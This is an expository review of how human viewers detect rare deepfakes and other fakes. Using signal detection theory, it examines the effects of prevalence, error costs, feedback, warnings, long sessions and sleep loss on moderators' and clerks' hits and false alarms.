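Suppose a clip gives the viewer evidence x, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so that the genuine curve has its centre at −d′/2 and the fake curve at +d′/2. The height of the fake curve at x, divided by the height of the genuine curve, is e^(d′x). This ratio is how many times more often a fake produces that much evidence than a genuine clip does. If p is the prevalence, the odds of a fake were p/(1 − p) before she looked, and afterwards they are

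[p/(1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

To be right as often as possible, she should answer "fake" whenever these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives the criterion that maximises accuracy:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When half the clips are fake, the logarithm is zero and the best cut-off is the midpoint. When 1% are fake, she should answer "fake" only if the evidence is at least 99 times as common in fakes as in genuine clips.

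That assumes the two kinds of error are equally bad. If a miss costs M, a false alarm costs A and right answers cost nothing, she should answer "fake" when the odds exceed A/M, and the best criterion becomes

c = ln[(1 − p)A / (pM)] / d′

The table applies this to a viewer with a d′ of 1.2, about that of the moderator in the earlier examples.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Fakes caught | Genuine clips reported |
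|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 20% | 1 | 1.16 | 29% | 4% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.83 | 0.06% | almost none |
| 1% | 10 | 1.91 | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 73% | 27% |

At 20% prevalence with equal costs, the reviewer's best strategy lets 71% of the fakes through. She is then right 82.6% of the time, against 80% for someone who passes every clip without watching it. At 1% prevalence, the best strategy catches six of every 10,000 fakes and is barely more accurate than passing everything. If her manager scores her on percent correct, missing nearly all the fakes is a reasonable response to a poorly chosen scoring rule, and urging her to concentrate will not change that.

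Realistic costs can push the best criterion a long way in the other direction. Suppose one payment request in 1,000 comes from a cloned voice, calling back on a known number uses 5 dollars' worth of the clerk's time, and a successful fraud costs 20,000 dollars. A miss is then 4,000 times as expensive as a false alarm. With a d′ of 1.2, the best criterion is −1.16, which means calling back on 96% of the fake requests and 71% of the genuine ones. The firm might as well have her call back on all of them. But each false alarm leaves the clerk with a delay and an irritated director, while she may never encounter a fraud, so her own best criterion could easily be much higher than the firm's.

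People adjust to prevalence, but by less than the formula implies. When Josephs and colleagues made only 20% of clips fake, viewers had a c of 0.48, although a c of about 1.16 would have maximized their accuracy. People also seem to adjust to payoffs. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a visual search study without AI material, found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately under unequal rewards than under equal ones. When reward and prevalence had opposing effects, the effect of prevalence was stronger, so a modest bonus for catching fakes may not offset their rarity.

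### What a "fake" verdict is worth

Lowering the criterion for calling a clip fake produces more false alarms, which make up a larger share of "fake" verdicts as fakes become rarer. Suppose a moderator keeps her morning rates of 73.3% hits and 28.1% false alarms on a queue of 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake. She would report 73 fakes and 2,782 genuine clips, so only 2.6% of her "fake" verdicts would be right. At the same rates, 39% would be right if 20% of the clips were fake, and 72% if half were.

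Her reports are still informative, since a clip she reports is 2.6 times as likely to be fake as one picked at random. But colleagues who follow up her reports will find about 38 genuine clips for each fake. They may reasonably conclude that the reports are not worth following up, and she may come to agree and stop making them.

### Searches for rare targets

Most of the evidence on how rarity affects detection comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner started this line of work in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Their volunteers looked for tools in artificial images of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

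Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets on 1% to 30% of trials with one that had targets on 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, the criterion for reporting a target was higher by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity hardly differed, at 0.13 standard deviations with an interval that includes zero. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because the largest and most precise studies found the smallest shifts, which suggests that some small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because those lacked the necessary data. The direction of the shift is still hardly in doubt. They found no sign that professionals such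 as radiologists and airport screeners avoid the effect.

Rarity may act in two other ways that the criterion does not describe well. First, according to a leading account that Caruso and colleagues summarise, searchers have a second threshold for how long they look before giving up, and they give up sooner when targets are rare. Someone scanning a face for a flaw might also stop early, which would leave her with less evidence as well as a stricter standard. Second, some misses happen when people who have pressed "absent" dozens of times in a row press it again by mistake. Observers can catch these mistakes if they get a chance to correct their last answer.

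Checking identity documents resembles deepfake detection more closely, because the checker must decide whether a face and a photograph show the same person. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, security professionals failed to detect rare fake IDs. *You shall not pass*, a related series of experiments, attributes such errors to a shift in criterion, in which people need less information to accept that two faces match as mismatches become rarer. None of these fakes were AI-generated, but the habit of accepting faces as genuine could plausibly carry over to deepfakes.

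Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested for the effect in email. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 messages containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, depending on the participant. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate. The sample was small, at 33 students according to the security company Kaspersky. If they were split evenly, 11 people received three attacks each at the 1% rate, or about 33 attacks in total. The published summary reports how often attacks succeeded but not how often people rejected harmless messages, so it is unclear whether the effect came from a higher criterion, lower sensitivity or lapses. These attacks were not AI-generated either.

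Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox" because a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. The filter can still reduce the number of attacks that succeed. If 2,000 of 10,000 emails are attacks and staff stop 90% of them, 200 succeed. A filter that removes 95% of the attacks leaves 100 among 8,100 emails, a prevalence of 1.2%. Even if staff then stop only half, just 50 succeed, though the firm may have expected 10 if it assumed staff would still stop 90%.

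### Political speeches and the role of feedback

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, by Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, seems to contradict all this. They ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants and concluded that the base rate, their term for prevalence, had no significant effect on discernment.

Only the third experiment varied the base rate. Its 1,006 participants each judged 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, presented as transcripts, audio, silent video or video with sound. One group got 4 fabricated speeches among the 20, and the other got 16. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but accuracy on each kind of speech did. The group with few fakes was 5.8 percentage points more accurate on fabricated speeches and 7.2 points less accurate on real ones. Participants therefore had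 a lower criterion for calling a speech fake when fakes were rare, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

The most likely explanation is feedback. Groh and colleagues didn't tell participants the base rate, and told them only at the end whether their answers were right. Josephs and colleagues, whose viewers did show the low-prevalence effect with deepfakes, told viewers whether they were right after every clip.

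Earlier work with simpler material supports this. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the in-between dots blue. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the task with and without feedback. Each person saw 200 dots, half of them blue, and then 400 dots, 10% of them blue. Once blue dots were rare, people who got feedback after every answer became less willing to say "blue", while those who got none became more willing. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions.

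Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can keep track of. Even without feedback, people can notice that they have not answered "fake" for a while, and if they suspect they are missing some fakes, they may start to answer "fake" on weaker evidence. Only people who get feedback can also notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, which leads them to require stronger evidence.

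Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern at the 20% and 80% rates that Groh and colleagues used. His participants searched for a letter T among Ls. The 106 who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who received no feedback did not miss more, but their false alarms increased.

Feedback does not explain everything. A lower criterion at low prevalence is an unreliable finding. It was weak and not statistically significant for skin lesions in *How one block of trials influences the next*. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of experts and novices judging blood cells, people without feedback did not shift significantly in either direction, according to Caruso and colleagues. The speech experiment also differed from the others in material and length.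 With only 20 speeches, people had little chance to learn how rare fakes were, and at 20% the fakes were not very rare. But these differences would explain the lack of a shift better than a shift in the wrong direction. There seems to be no experiment that varied both prevalence and feedback with deepfakes, which could settle the matter.

If feedback shapes the habit of answering "real", its effect depends on which mistakes people hear about at work. A moderator rarely learns the truth about a clip she has passed, but a wrongly removed video brings an appeal. A clerk who refuses a genuine request hears about it within the hour. This lopsided feedback should teach people that their mistakes are nearly always false alarms, and so raise their criterion for calling something fake. This is an inference, but Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which the opposite imbalance,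 exaggerated feedback about misses, made people too ready to report a cancer. Researchers have also tried planting known targets and giving feedback on them, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. A later section returns to this method.

### What warnings change

A warning, by contrast, raises the viewer's estimate of p without changing the pixels, so by the formula above it should lower her criterion. Her sensitivity would rise only if the warning also made her look longer or at more informative areas.

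The most quoted figure on warnings is that 78.4% of warned viewers failed to identify a deepfake. It comes from *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), in which Lewis, Vu and colleagues showed about 1,080 people in the UK five short videos of Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine videos. In the other two groups, the fourth video was a well-made deepfake.

The researchers gave two of the groups no warning and asked them afterwards whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen only genuine videos, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake. So in conditions similar to natural browsing, the deepfake aroused no extra suspicion.

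The 78.4% figure comes from the third group, 365 people who knew that at least one video was a deepfake and had to pick out the fakes. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake and nothing else. The other 78.4% all chose at least one genuine video. About 33% of the group chose a single genuine video, so they certainly missed the deepfake. Another 45% chose several videos, and many of those selections may have included the deepfake. The 78.4% figure is therefore a better measure of false alarms than of misses.

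Of these viewers who chose one video, 39.3% chose the deepfake, almost twice the 20% expected if they had picked one of the five at random. If each of them chose the video that looked most suspicious, that rate corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, close to the value for students watching talking heads in the University of Florida study.

The experiment cannot show what effect the warning had, because the unwarned groups answered a different question. Lewis and colleagues say only that participants' many multiple selections suggest a more general scepticism. A side result also suggests this. Among people who saw only genuine videos, those who had already heard of deepfakes were 14 percentage points more likely to report something odd. People who had heard of deepfakes were not significantly better than others at noticing the real deepfake.

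The fifth political-speech experiment is a cleaner test. Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech and counted the answers that expressed suspicion of a fabrication. Some participants saw an obviously fake video at the start and others saw it at the end. Seeing it first raised false suspicion of genuine speeches by 6.3 percentage points. It also raised correct suspicion of fabricated ones by 7.4 points, though this increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). A lower criterion would produce roughly this pattern, and nothing in it suggests better discrimination.

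The same experiment shows how strong the habit of answering "real" is when nobody mentions fakes. In written remarks, viewers expressed suspicion of 32.4% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones, which gives a bias toward "real" (c) of about 1.0. When the researchers had asked other people directly whether such videos were fabricated, those people caught 72% of the same kind of deepfake, and c was about 0.25. The gap is partly due to the method, because written remarks are a less sensitive measure than yes-or-no answers. Even so, asking "is this fake?" probably acts as a warning, so nearly every laboratory detection rate describes people who have been warned.

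Other studies found similar side effects. *The negative consequences of informing voters about deepfakes*, by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), which Lewis and colleagues cite, reports that a general warning made people disbelieve the accompanying video, whether it was real or fake. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), participants who received advice on tell-tale signs did better on fake faces and worse on real ones, apparently because the advice, like a warning, made them label more faces of both kinds as fake.

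Not every message shifts people that far. Participants in *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) knew that half of the videos were deepfakes, yet only 41% of their answers were "fake". *Deepfakes* (2024), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, attached content warnings to four of the eight deepfakes shown to its treatment group. The warnings changed neither accuracy nor the lean towards "real", although a viewer who believed them would have got those four right. With 163 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Clark and Lewandowsky found in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfakes still influenced people who had been warned about them, so even believing a warning may not be enough.

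Real gains in sensitivity seem to require good instruction in what to look for. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports such a gain on 47 photographs and 50 AI-generated images.

A warning that only lowers the criterion can still be useful if it is specific. A warning that someone is phoning suppliers this week with the finance director's voice gives people reason to suspect certain calls more than others. A standing notice that deepfakes are everywhere applies equally to every clip. Suppose such a notice lowers a moderator's c from 0.5 to 0 in the queue of 10,000 clips with 100 fakes, while her d′ stays at 1.2. She will catch about 19 more fakes and report about 1,370 more genuine clips. If each report takes a minute to check, each extra fake caught takes about an hour and a quarter of checking.

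## Long sessions and the decline in detection

The calculations so far use one hit rate and one false-alarm rate for a moderator's whole queue. But watching 10,000 clips of 12 seconds each would take her more than 30 hours, and people who monitor anything for long tend to detect less as they go on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Research on the decline in detection began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing submarines. He imitated the radar with a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally took a double step, which observers had to report. Over a two-hour watch, detections fell steeply in the first half hour and more gently after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). In later experiments with faster tasks, detections declined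 within five minutes. The smooth curve of decline is an average over many people, though, and few individuals follow it closely.

Mackworth also tried to stop the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the subject, that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call hardly rests the eyes, so tired eyesight is a poor explanation for the decline.

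### Stricter, less sensitive or not looking

Mackworth and his early successors mostly counted detections, and from counts alone they could not tell whether a decline came from lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. In 1963 two teams applied signal detection theory to this question and reached opposite conclusions.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers' criterion became stricter while their d′ stayed the same. Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not fall in that study, so there was no decrement to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a steadily moving clock hand that sometimes paused for an instant, and found that d′ fell, even in a forced-choice version that required no criterion. This is good evidence against a change of criterion alone, but it doesn't rule out lapses of attention, because someone who was daydreaming when the hand paused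 can only guess.

Jerison and Pickett raised that third possibility in the same year, suggesting that observers keep deciding, deliberately or not, whether to attend to the display.

The pace of the task seemed to explain part of the disagreement. When Jane Mackworth asked people to spot slightly brighter flashes among ordinary ones, their sensitivity (d′) fell if the flashes came quickly and held steady if they came slowly. Raja Parasuraman, first with Davies in 1977 and then alone in 1979, sorted the published experiments and found that sensitivity declined only when events came at least once every 2.5 seconds or so and observers had to compare each one with a standard they remembered. He called tasks that require this comparison from memory successive. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the comparison is present at once.

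His own experiment shows the difference. People listened to sounds for 45 minutes, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In the simultaneous task, they had to detect a tone hidden in some of the bursts of noise. In the successive task, they had to detect tones slightly louder than the rest, so they had to remember how loud the ordinary tone was. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and pace, as they would with a stricter criterion, but d′ fell only in the fast successive task.

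John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the field at about the same time and found that the criterion consistently became stricter, which often accounted for the whole decline. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. For the moderator with a d′ of 1.2, that drop would lower hits from 73% to about 69% if her criterion stayed the same.

In 1995, See and colleagues seemed to overturn this view. They pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions, and found an average effect size of 0.71 for the loss of sensitivity. The effect size is the fall in sensitivity from the first period to the last, divided by a measure of random variation in the scores, so it does not mean that d′ fell by 0.71. The table gives the averages by type of task, with the number of conditions in brackets. Sensory signals are physical changes, such as a dimmer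 light, and symbolic signals are particular letters or digits.

| Comparison | Pace | Sensory signals | Symbolic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Slow | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Simultaneous | Fast | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive | Slow | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| Successive | Fast | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

The bottom row doesn't stand out, contrary to what Parasuraman's account would predict. See and colleagues concluded that people lose sensitivity in a wide variety of tasks. However, their regression analysis did show part of Parasuraman's pattern. For successive tasks with sensory signals, the predicted loss was near zero at the slowest pace and about 1.0 at the fastest. Looking for flaws in a face comes closest to this kind of task.

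### When false alarms are too rare to count

Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that much of the apparent loss could be an artefact of short, easy tasks, in which people raise almost no false alarms.

Suppose an observer detects 84% of signals and raises one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary items, for a d′ of about 4.1. If her criterion later becomes stricter by half a standard deviation, her hit rate falls to 69% and her false-alarm rate to about one in 6,000, while her d′ stays at 4.1. In a block with 100 ordinary items, a researcher will probably see no false alarms at either time. Because z is not finite for a false-alarm rate of zero, the researcher substitutes a small rate such as 1%, and the calculated d′ falls from 3.3 to 2.8.

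Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to report words for four-legged creatures in a stream of words. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the second group, some were lures, which named creatures without four legs and drew more false alarms. Sensitivity fell in both groups when it was calculated from all the responses, but when it was calculated from the targets and lures alone, it did not fall and only the criterion changed.

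Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, replied that this experiment was unsuitable for measuring changes in sensitivity and bias, and that the analysis missed the ways such changes can appear. Klein and Feltmate add that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the older literature. Thomson and colleagues' arithmetic is still sound, so the disagreement is about how many results their objection explains. It can't easily explain Jane Mackworth and Taylor's results, because their observers raised many false alarms in most conditions.

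Psychometric curves, which plot "yes" answers against signal strength, can help distinguish a loss of sensitivity from lapses. They showed a loss of sensitivity in McCarley and Yamani's *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, but none in the reanalysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*. The usual measures had shown a highly significant loss in the reanalysed data, but the curves indicated that this was due to lapses. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants did worse because their memory of the standard had become less precise, not because their eyesight had worsened.

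Most later evidence is also against a loss of sensitivity. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only weak evidence for lower sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) found that criterion shifts and lapses accounted for most of the decline.

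*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* is the most demanding test. Its 356 participants completed 40 trials a minute, reporting when two small marks in flickering visual noise were further apart than a set distance. Under Parasuraman's scheme, sensitivity should fall when a task combines a fast pace with a remembered standard, as this one did, but the study found decisive evidence against a fall. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

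In most of these tasks people press a key for a signal and do nothing otherwise, so a missing response may mean "no" or that the person wasn't paying attention. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) required an answer to every image, as most deepfake experiments do. Participants judged whether each image had stayed on screen for a short or a long time. Over time they became less willing to answer "long" (their criterion rose), but their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly. They also left more images unanswered as time went on, but this did not cause the change in criterion.

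On current evidence, a long session reliably makes people stricter about what they report and more prone to lapses. It may also reduce sensitivity itself, but that effect is probably small and hard to reproduce.

Deepfake clips would be unusually good material for settling this question. In 1970, Swets and Kristofferson advised vigilance researchers to use signals weak enough to keep sensitivity (d′) between 1 and 2, and to seek false-alarm rates above 2%. The baseline viewers in the deepfake experiment by Josephs and colleagues met both conditions.

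People's attention can decline while their hit rate stays steady. Gyles and colleagues asked 180 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers and to judge, every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, whether four numbers pointed to malicious activity. Hits and false alarms barely changed between the first four minutes and the last four. But the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and the share of lapses in which people guessed "malicious" fell from 70% to 56%. People also became more precise at averaging the numbers, which offset some of the harm. Likewise, a moderator could get better at spotting a particular kind of fake while watching fewer of her clips properly, and her hit rate would not reveal it.

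### Why people report less

According to one group of theories, monitoring uses up a limited mental resource that only rest can restore. If so, detection should decline faster on harder tasks, and it often does. Feedback or a reward might make people try harder from the start, but their performance should still decline at about the same rate, because trying harder does not restore the resource.

Other researchers think that the supply of attention stays constant, but people direct more and more of it away from the task. Monitoring is dull, so attention drifts to dinner or an argument with a colleague. In one version of this theory, people gradually lose the control needed to keep their attention on the task. In another, they unconsciously weigh what they could be doing instead. Either way, lapses should become more frequent, and anything that makes the task more engaging should slow or stop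 the decline.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested these predictions against each other. For nine minutes, 595 students watched for a zero among briefly flashed Ds and backward Ds, with a ten-second pause after each of five blocks. During the pause, half saw their accuracy and the others saw only a countdown. Without feedback, d′ fell by about 0.17 per block, or roughly 0.7 from the first block to the last, compared with only 0.03 per block with feedback.

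Both groups had the same pauses, so extra rest cannot explain the difference. This is hard to explain as the draining of a mental resource, and so is the effect of the telephone call in Mackworth's experiment. The fall in d′ is weaker evidence that students lost the ability to tell a zero from a D. Robison and colleagues calculated d′ from hits and false alarms, which cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from lapses in attention. Feedback may simply have kept people looking.

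A third explanation is that signals are often rarer than people expect at the start of a session. As people learn the true rate, they report fewer signals, until they report about as many as actually occur. This explanation predicts a stricter criterion and fewer false alarms with no change in sensitivity, and it doesn't depend on lapses. In 1978, Craig found strong support for it in 30 published studies. Baddeley and Colquhoun had already found in 1969 that the criterion rose more over a session when signals were rarer, while d′ did not change.

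When fakes are rare, this drift could cause a moderator to miss most of them. In the queue of 10,000 clips with 100 fakes, a moderator whose d′ is 1.2 would report 2,855 clips at her morning rates. If she drifted to reporting only 100 clips, about 12 of them would be fakes, and she would miss the other 88 fakes in the queue.

Klein and Feltmate expect that several of these explanations often apply at once. A moderator may require more evidence before calling something fake because she has seen few fakes, and also stop looking because she is bored. These two problems have different remedies, though. Feedback should help with boredom, but if it is mostly about false alarms, it could make her require even more evidence.

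### Experts who set their own pace

In laboratory vigilance tasks, unlike in most office jobs, the next item arrives whether or not the observer is ready. Participants also have little reason to care how well they do. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss Hancock's argument that researchers create the decline in detection by imposing the task. They answer that similar failures occur in automated driving and military surveillance, but also cite evidence that people do better when they control the pace.

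In the largest test of self-paced work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), 360 specialists read mammograms from 1,069,566 women, choosing their own speed and breaks. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, and 3.24% by the 200th woman since their last break of 20 minutes or more. Their average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. Their cancer detection rate did not change significantly, so their overall accuracy rose.

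In half of the data, two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end of the batch can't explain the decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute it to specialists applying a stricter criterion for recall and being readier to stop searching sooner, with no change in d′.

The British data on missed cancers are consistent with no decline in detection, but also with specialists finding several percent fewer cancers late in a long session. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five extra mammograms. Over 200 mammograms that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with a 95% interval from roughly a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, found a small decline. Over the first 100 cases, detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms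 by 19%. The British estimate over the same number of cases is a fall of about 4%, so the two studies may well have measured the same effect.

There are few other field studies. Airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, taking a break when they wanted one, caught as many simulated threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes. A study of 16 radar operators with simulated events mixed into live air traffic also found no decline, but the group may have been too small to reveal one.

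The mammography results also cast some doubt on the idea that people become stricter only because they learn how rare the signals are. Experienced specialists already know that fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, yet the recall rate rose again after a 20-minute break and rose further after a night away. Specialists' expectations may depend more on the last hour's cases than on years of experience, or they may become stricter because they are hurrying.

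### Where checking for fakes fits

Everything in this part is inference from the studies above, none of which used AI-generated material.

Spotting synthetic media is mostly a successive task. A viewer compares a mouth with her memory of how mouths move, and an employee compares a voice on the phone with his memory of the finance director. Some checks are simultaneous, such as comparing lips with the sound, a face with the neck below it, or a visitor with a passport photograph. If memory of the standard becomes less precise during a session, as Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest, accuracy on these side-by-side checks should decline less.

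The pace is usually slower than in the laboratory. A moderator who watches each 12-second clip to the end sees five a minute, far below the 24 a minute at which sensitivity is at risk in Parasuraman's scheme. But the baseline viewers in the experiment by Josephs and colleagues answered after a median of 2.8 seconds, or about 21 clips a minute without pauses. Someone clicking through still images could easily go faster, and someone monitoring several live streams can't slow the streams down.

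A long self-paced session will therefore most likely make the moderator's criterion stricter, so that she catches fewer fakes and reports fewer genuine clips. The mammogram specialists' false-alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases of the day to 3.5% after the 90th, a criterion shift of about 0.14 standard deviations. The same shift would lower the moderator's hits from 73% to 69% and her false alarms from 28% to 24%. Because her curves for real and fake clips overlap so much, she would miss fakes that a specialist with clearer evidence might still catch.

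This prediction is uncertain because moderators seldom learn the truth about clips they have passed, and in the experiments on rare blue dots, people who got no feedback became readier to report them. But participants in vigilance experiments usually get no feedback during the session either, and their criterion still becomes stricter. The mammogram specialists also became stricter over hours of work without learning which cancers they had missed. A stricter criterion therefore remains more likely.

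Lapses should also increase, most of all in long queues of similar clips with very few fakes. If the software passes unanswered clips as genuine, any fake the reviewer fails to respond to goes undetected.

A loss of sensitivity is the least certain of the three and should matter mainly in fast queues. An employee who takes varied phone calls talks to people all day, so his attention has less opportunity to drift than a radar operator's. For him, the rarity of fakes is probably a greater problem than the length of the shift.

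### Tests with AI-generated material

No published experiment appears to have followed people through hours of judging deepfakes, or to have measured how content moderators' accuracy changes over a shift. Most research on moderators is about how the work affects them. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), for example, assessed the mental health of 166 moderators at an international contractor and compared a smaller American group with technology support workers.

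The studies that come closest to testing long sessions are short. In *Warning*, listeners judged 20 voice clips, and the number of correct answers was about the same at every position from first to last. This is evidence against a rapid decline in detection, but 20 clips is a very short test of sustained attention, and listeners' criterion for calling a clip fake could have changed without altering the share of correct answers.

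*Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024) compared the two halves of an eye-tracking session. All 20 participants answered faster in the second half, and 13 were more accurate. The researchers attribute the speed to fatigue and the accuracy to familiarity with the task. Practice could explain both changes, and an improvement in 13 of 20 people could easily occur by chance. Participants also learned their accuracy at the midpoint, which might have changed how they answered.

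Two older studies of online workers give conflicting hints, and neither involved AI fakes. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), experts and paid crowd workers tried to identify fake social media accounts. Both groups spent less time on each profile as they went on, but only the crowd workers became less accurate. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the quality of crowd workers' output stayed consistent for as long as they kept at a task. Those workers could stop whenever they were tired or bored, so the finding may not apply to moderators who have to meet a quota.

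A recent deepfake study shows how easily practice can hide fatigue. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos, told them after each answer whether the video was real, and then showed them the same videos in a new order. They repeated the procedure with a second collection of videos. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the published error rates.

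| Collection and round | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb, first | 63.3% | 51.1% | 24.5% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| FakeAVCeleb, second | 68.0% | 61.2% | 25.2% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge, first | 59.5% | 46.6% | 27.6% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge, second | 68.2% | 61.4% | 25.1% | 0.96 | 0.19 |

In both second rounds, people had a higher d′ and a lower criterion, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. But they had already seen the answers, so some of them were probably remembering individual videos. Fatigue would have shown up only if its effect outweighed that advantage.

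Accuracy dropped from 68.0% at the end of the first collection to 59.5% at the start of the second. Participants may have been tired, the new videos may have been harder, or participants may simply have had no remembered answers to rely on. Everyone saw the collections in the same order, and Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. An experiment could separate them by showing new clips throughout, shuffling them differently for each person, withholding the answers and running for at least an hour.

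## Sleep loss, time pressure and stress

Like long hours, sleep loss, time pressure and acute stress can wear down a person who checks for fakes. They do so in different ways, though people often call all of them fatigue. Sleeping for only five hours can interrupt her attention. Having eight seconds for each item makes her stop gathering evidence early. A caller who insists that the company will lose a contract unless she pays by noon can cause acute stress, which changes what she attends to and which mistake she fears most.

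Researchers who run experiments on fakes usually try to keep participants from getting tired. Arisoy and colleagues used short clips and added two six-second rests, and *Human vs. AI* (2024) split its 120 images into two sets so that nobody judged more than 60. These are sensible ways to measure what rested people can do, but no published experiment appears to have tested sleep-deprived or acutely stressed people on deepfakes, cloned voices or phishing (fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender). More studies have examined time limits, including two that used AI-generated material.

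### Sleep loss

The standard test of sleepiness is the psychomotor vigilance task. A person watches a screen, usually for ten minutes, and presses a button whenever a stimulus appears, at random intervals of a few seconds. Hemmerich and colleagues list its main measures as the variability of response times, the number of lapses and the number of false presses. A lapse in this task usually means a response slower than half a second, rather than an item answered without being examined, though a brief loss of attention can cause either. If a clip stays on the screen until the moderator answers, half a second of inattention only delays the answer by half a second. On a live video call, the only visible glitch may come and go in that time.

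Sleep loss affects this simple task more than harder ones. *A meta-analysis of the impact of short-term sleep deprivation on cognitive variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) found a large increase in lapses of simple attention but only a small, non-significant fall in reasoning accuracy. One explanation is that a dull task does less to keep a sleepy person engaged.

People who are short of sleep are also poor judges of how much it affects them. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks. Lapses of attention kept increasing in the four-hour and six-hour groups, while their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then hardly changed. A moderator who feels used to short nights may therefore still be becoming less attentive.

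The closest work to deepfake detection is again on matching unfamiliar faces. In *Perceptual impairment in face identification with poor sleep*, Beattie, Walsh and colleagues (2016) gave people 40 pairs of photographs, half showing one person and half showing two similar-looking people, with no time limit. The first experiment tested 102 visitors to a science centre, 25 of whom had symptoms of insomnia. The second compared 25 people who had slept 6.5 hours or less on each of three nights, averaging 5.2 hours, with 25 people who had slept about eight hours.

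Both groups of poor sleepers made more errors, but of different kinds. If an impostor counts as the signal, the people with insomnia had fewer hits and about the same number of false alarms. The short sleepers mainly had more false alarms, and their drop in hits was not statistically significant. These results suggest lower sensitivity with no consistent change in criterion, but Beattie and colleagues did not calculate either measure, and the test could not distinguish lapses from a real loss of discrimination.

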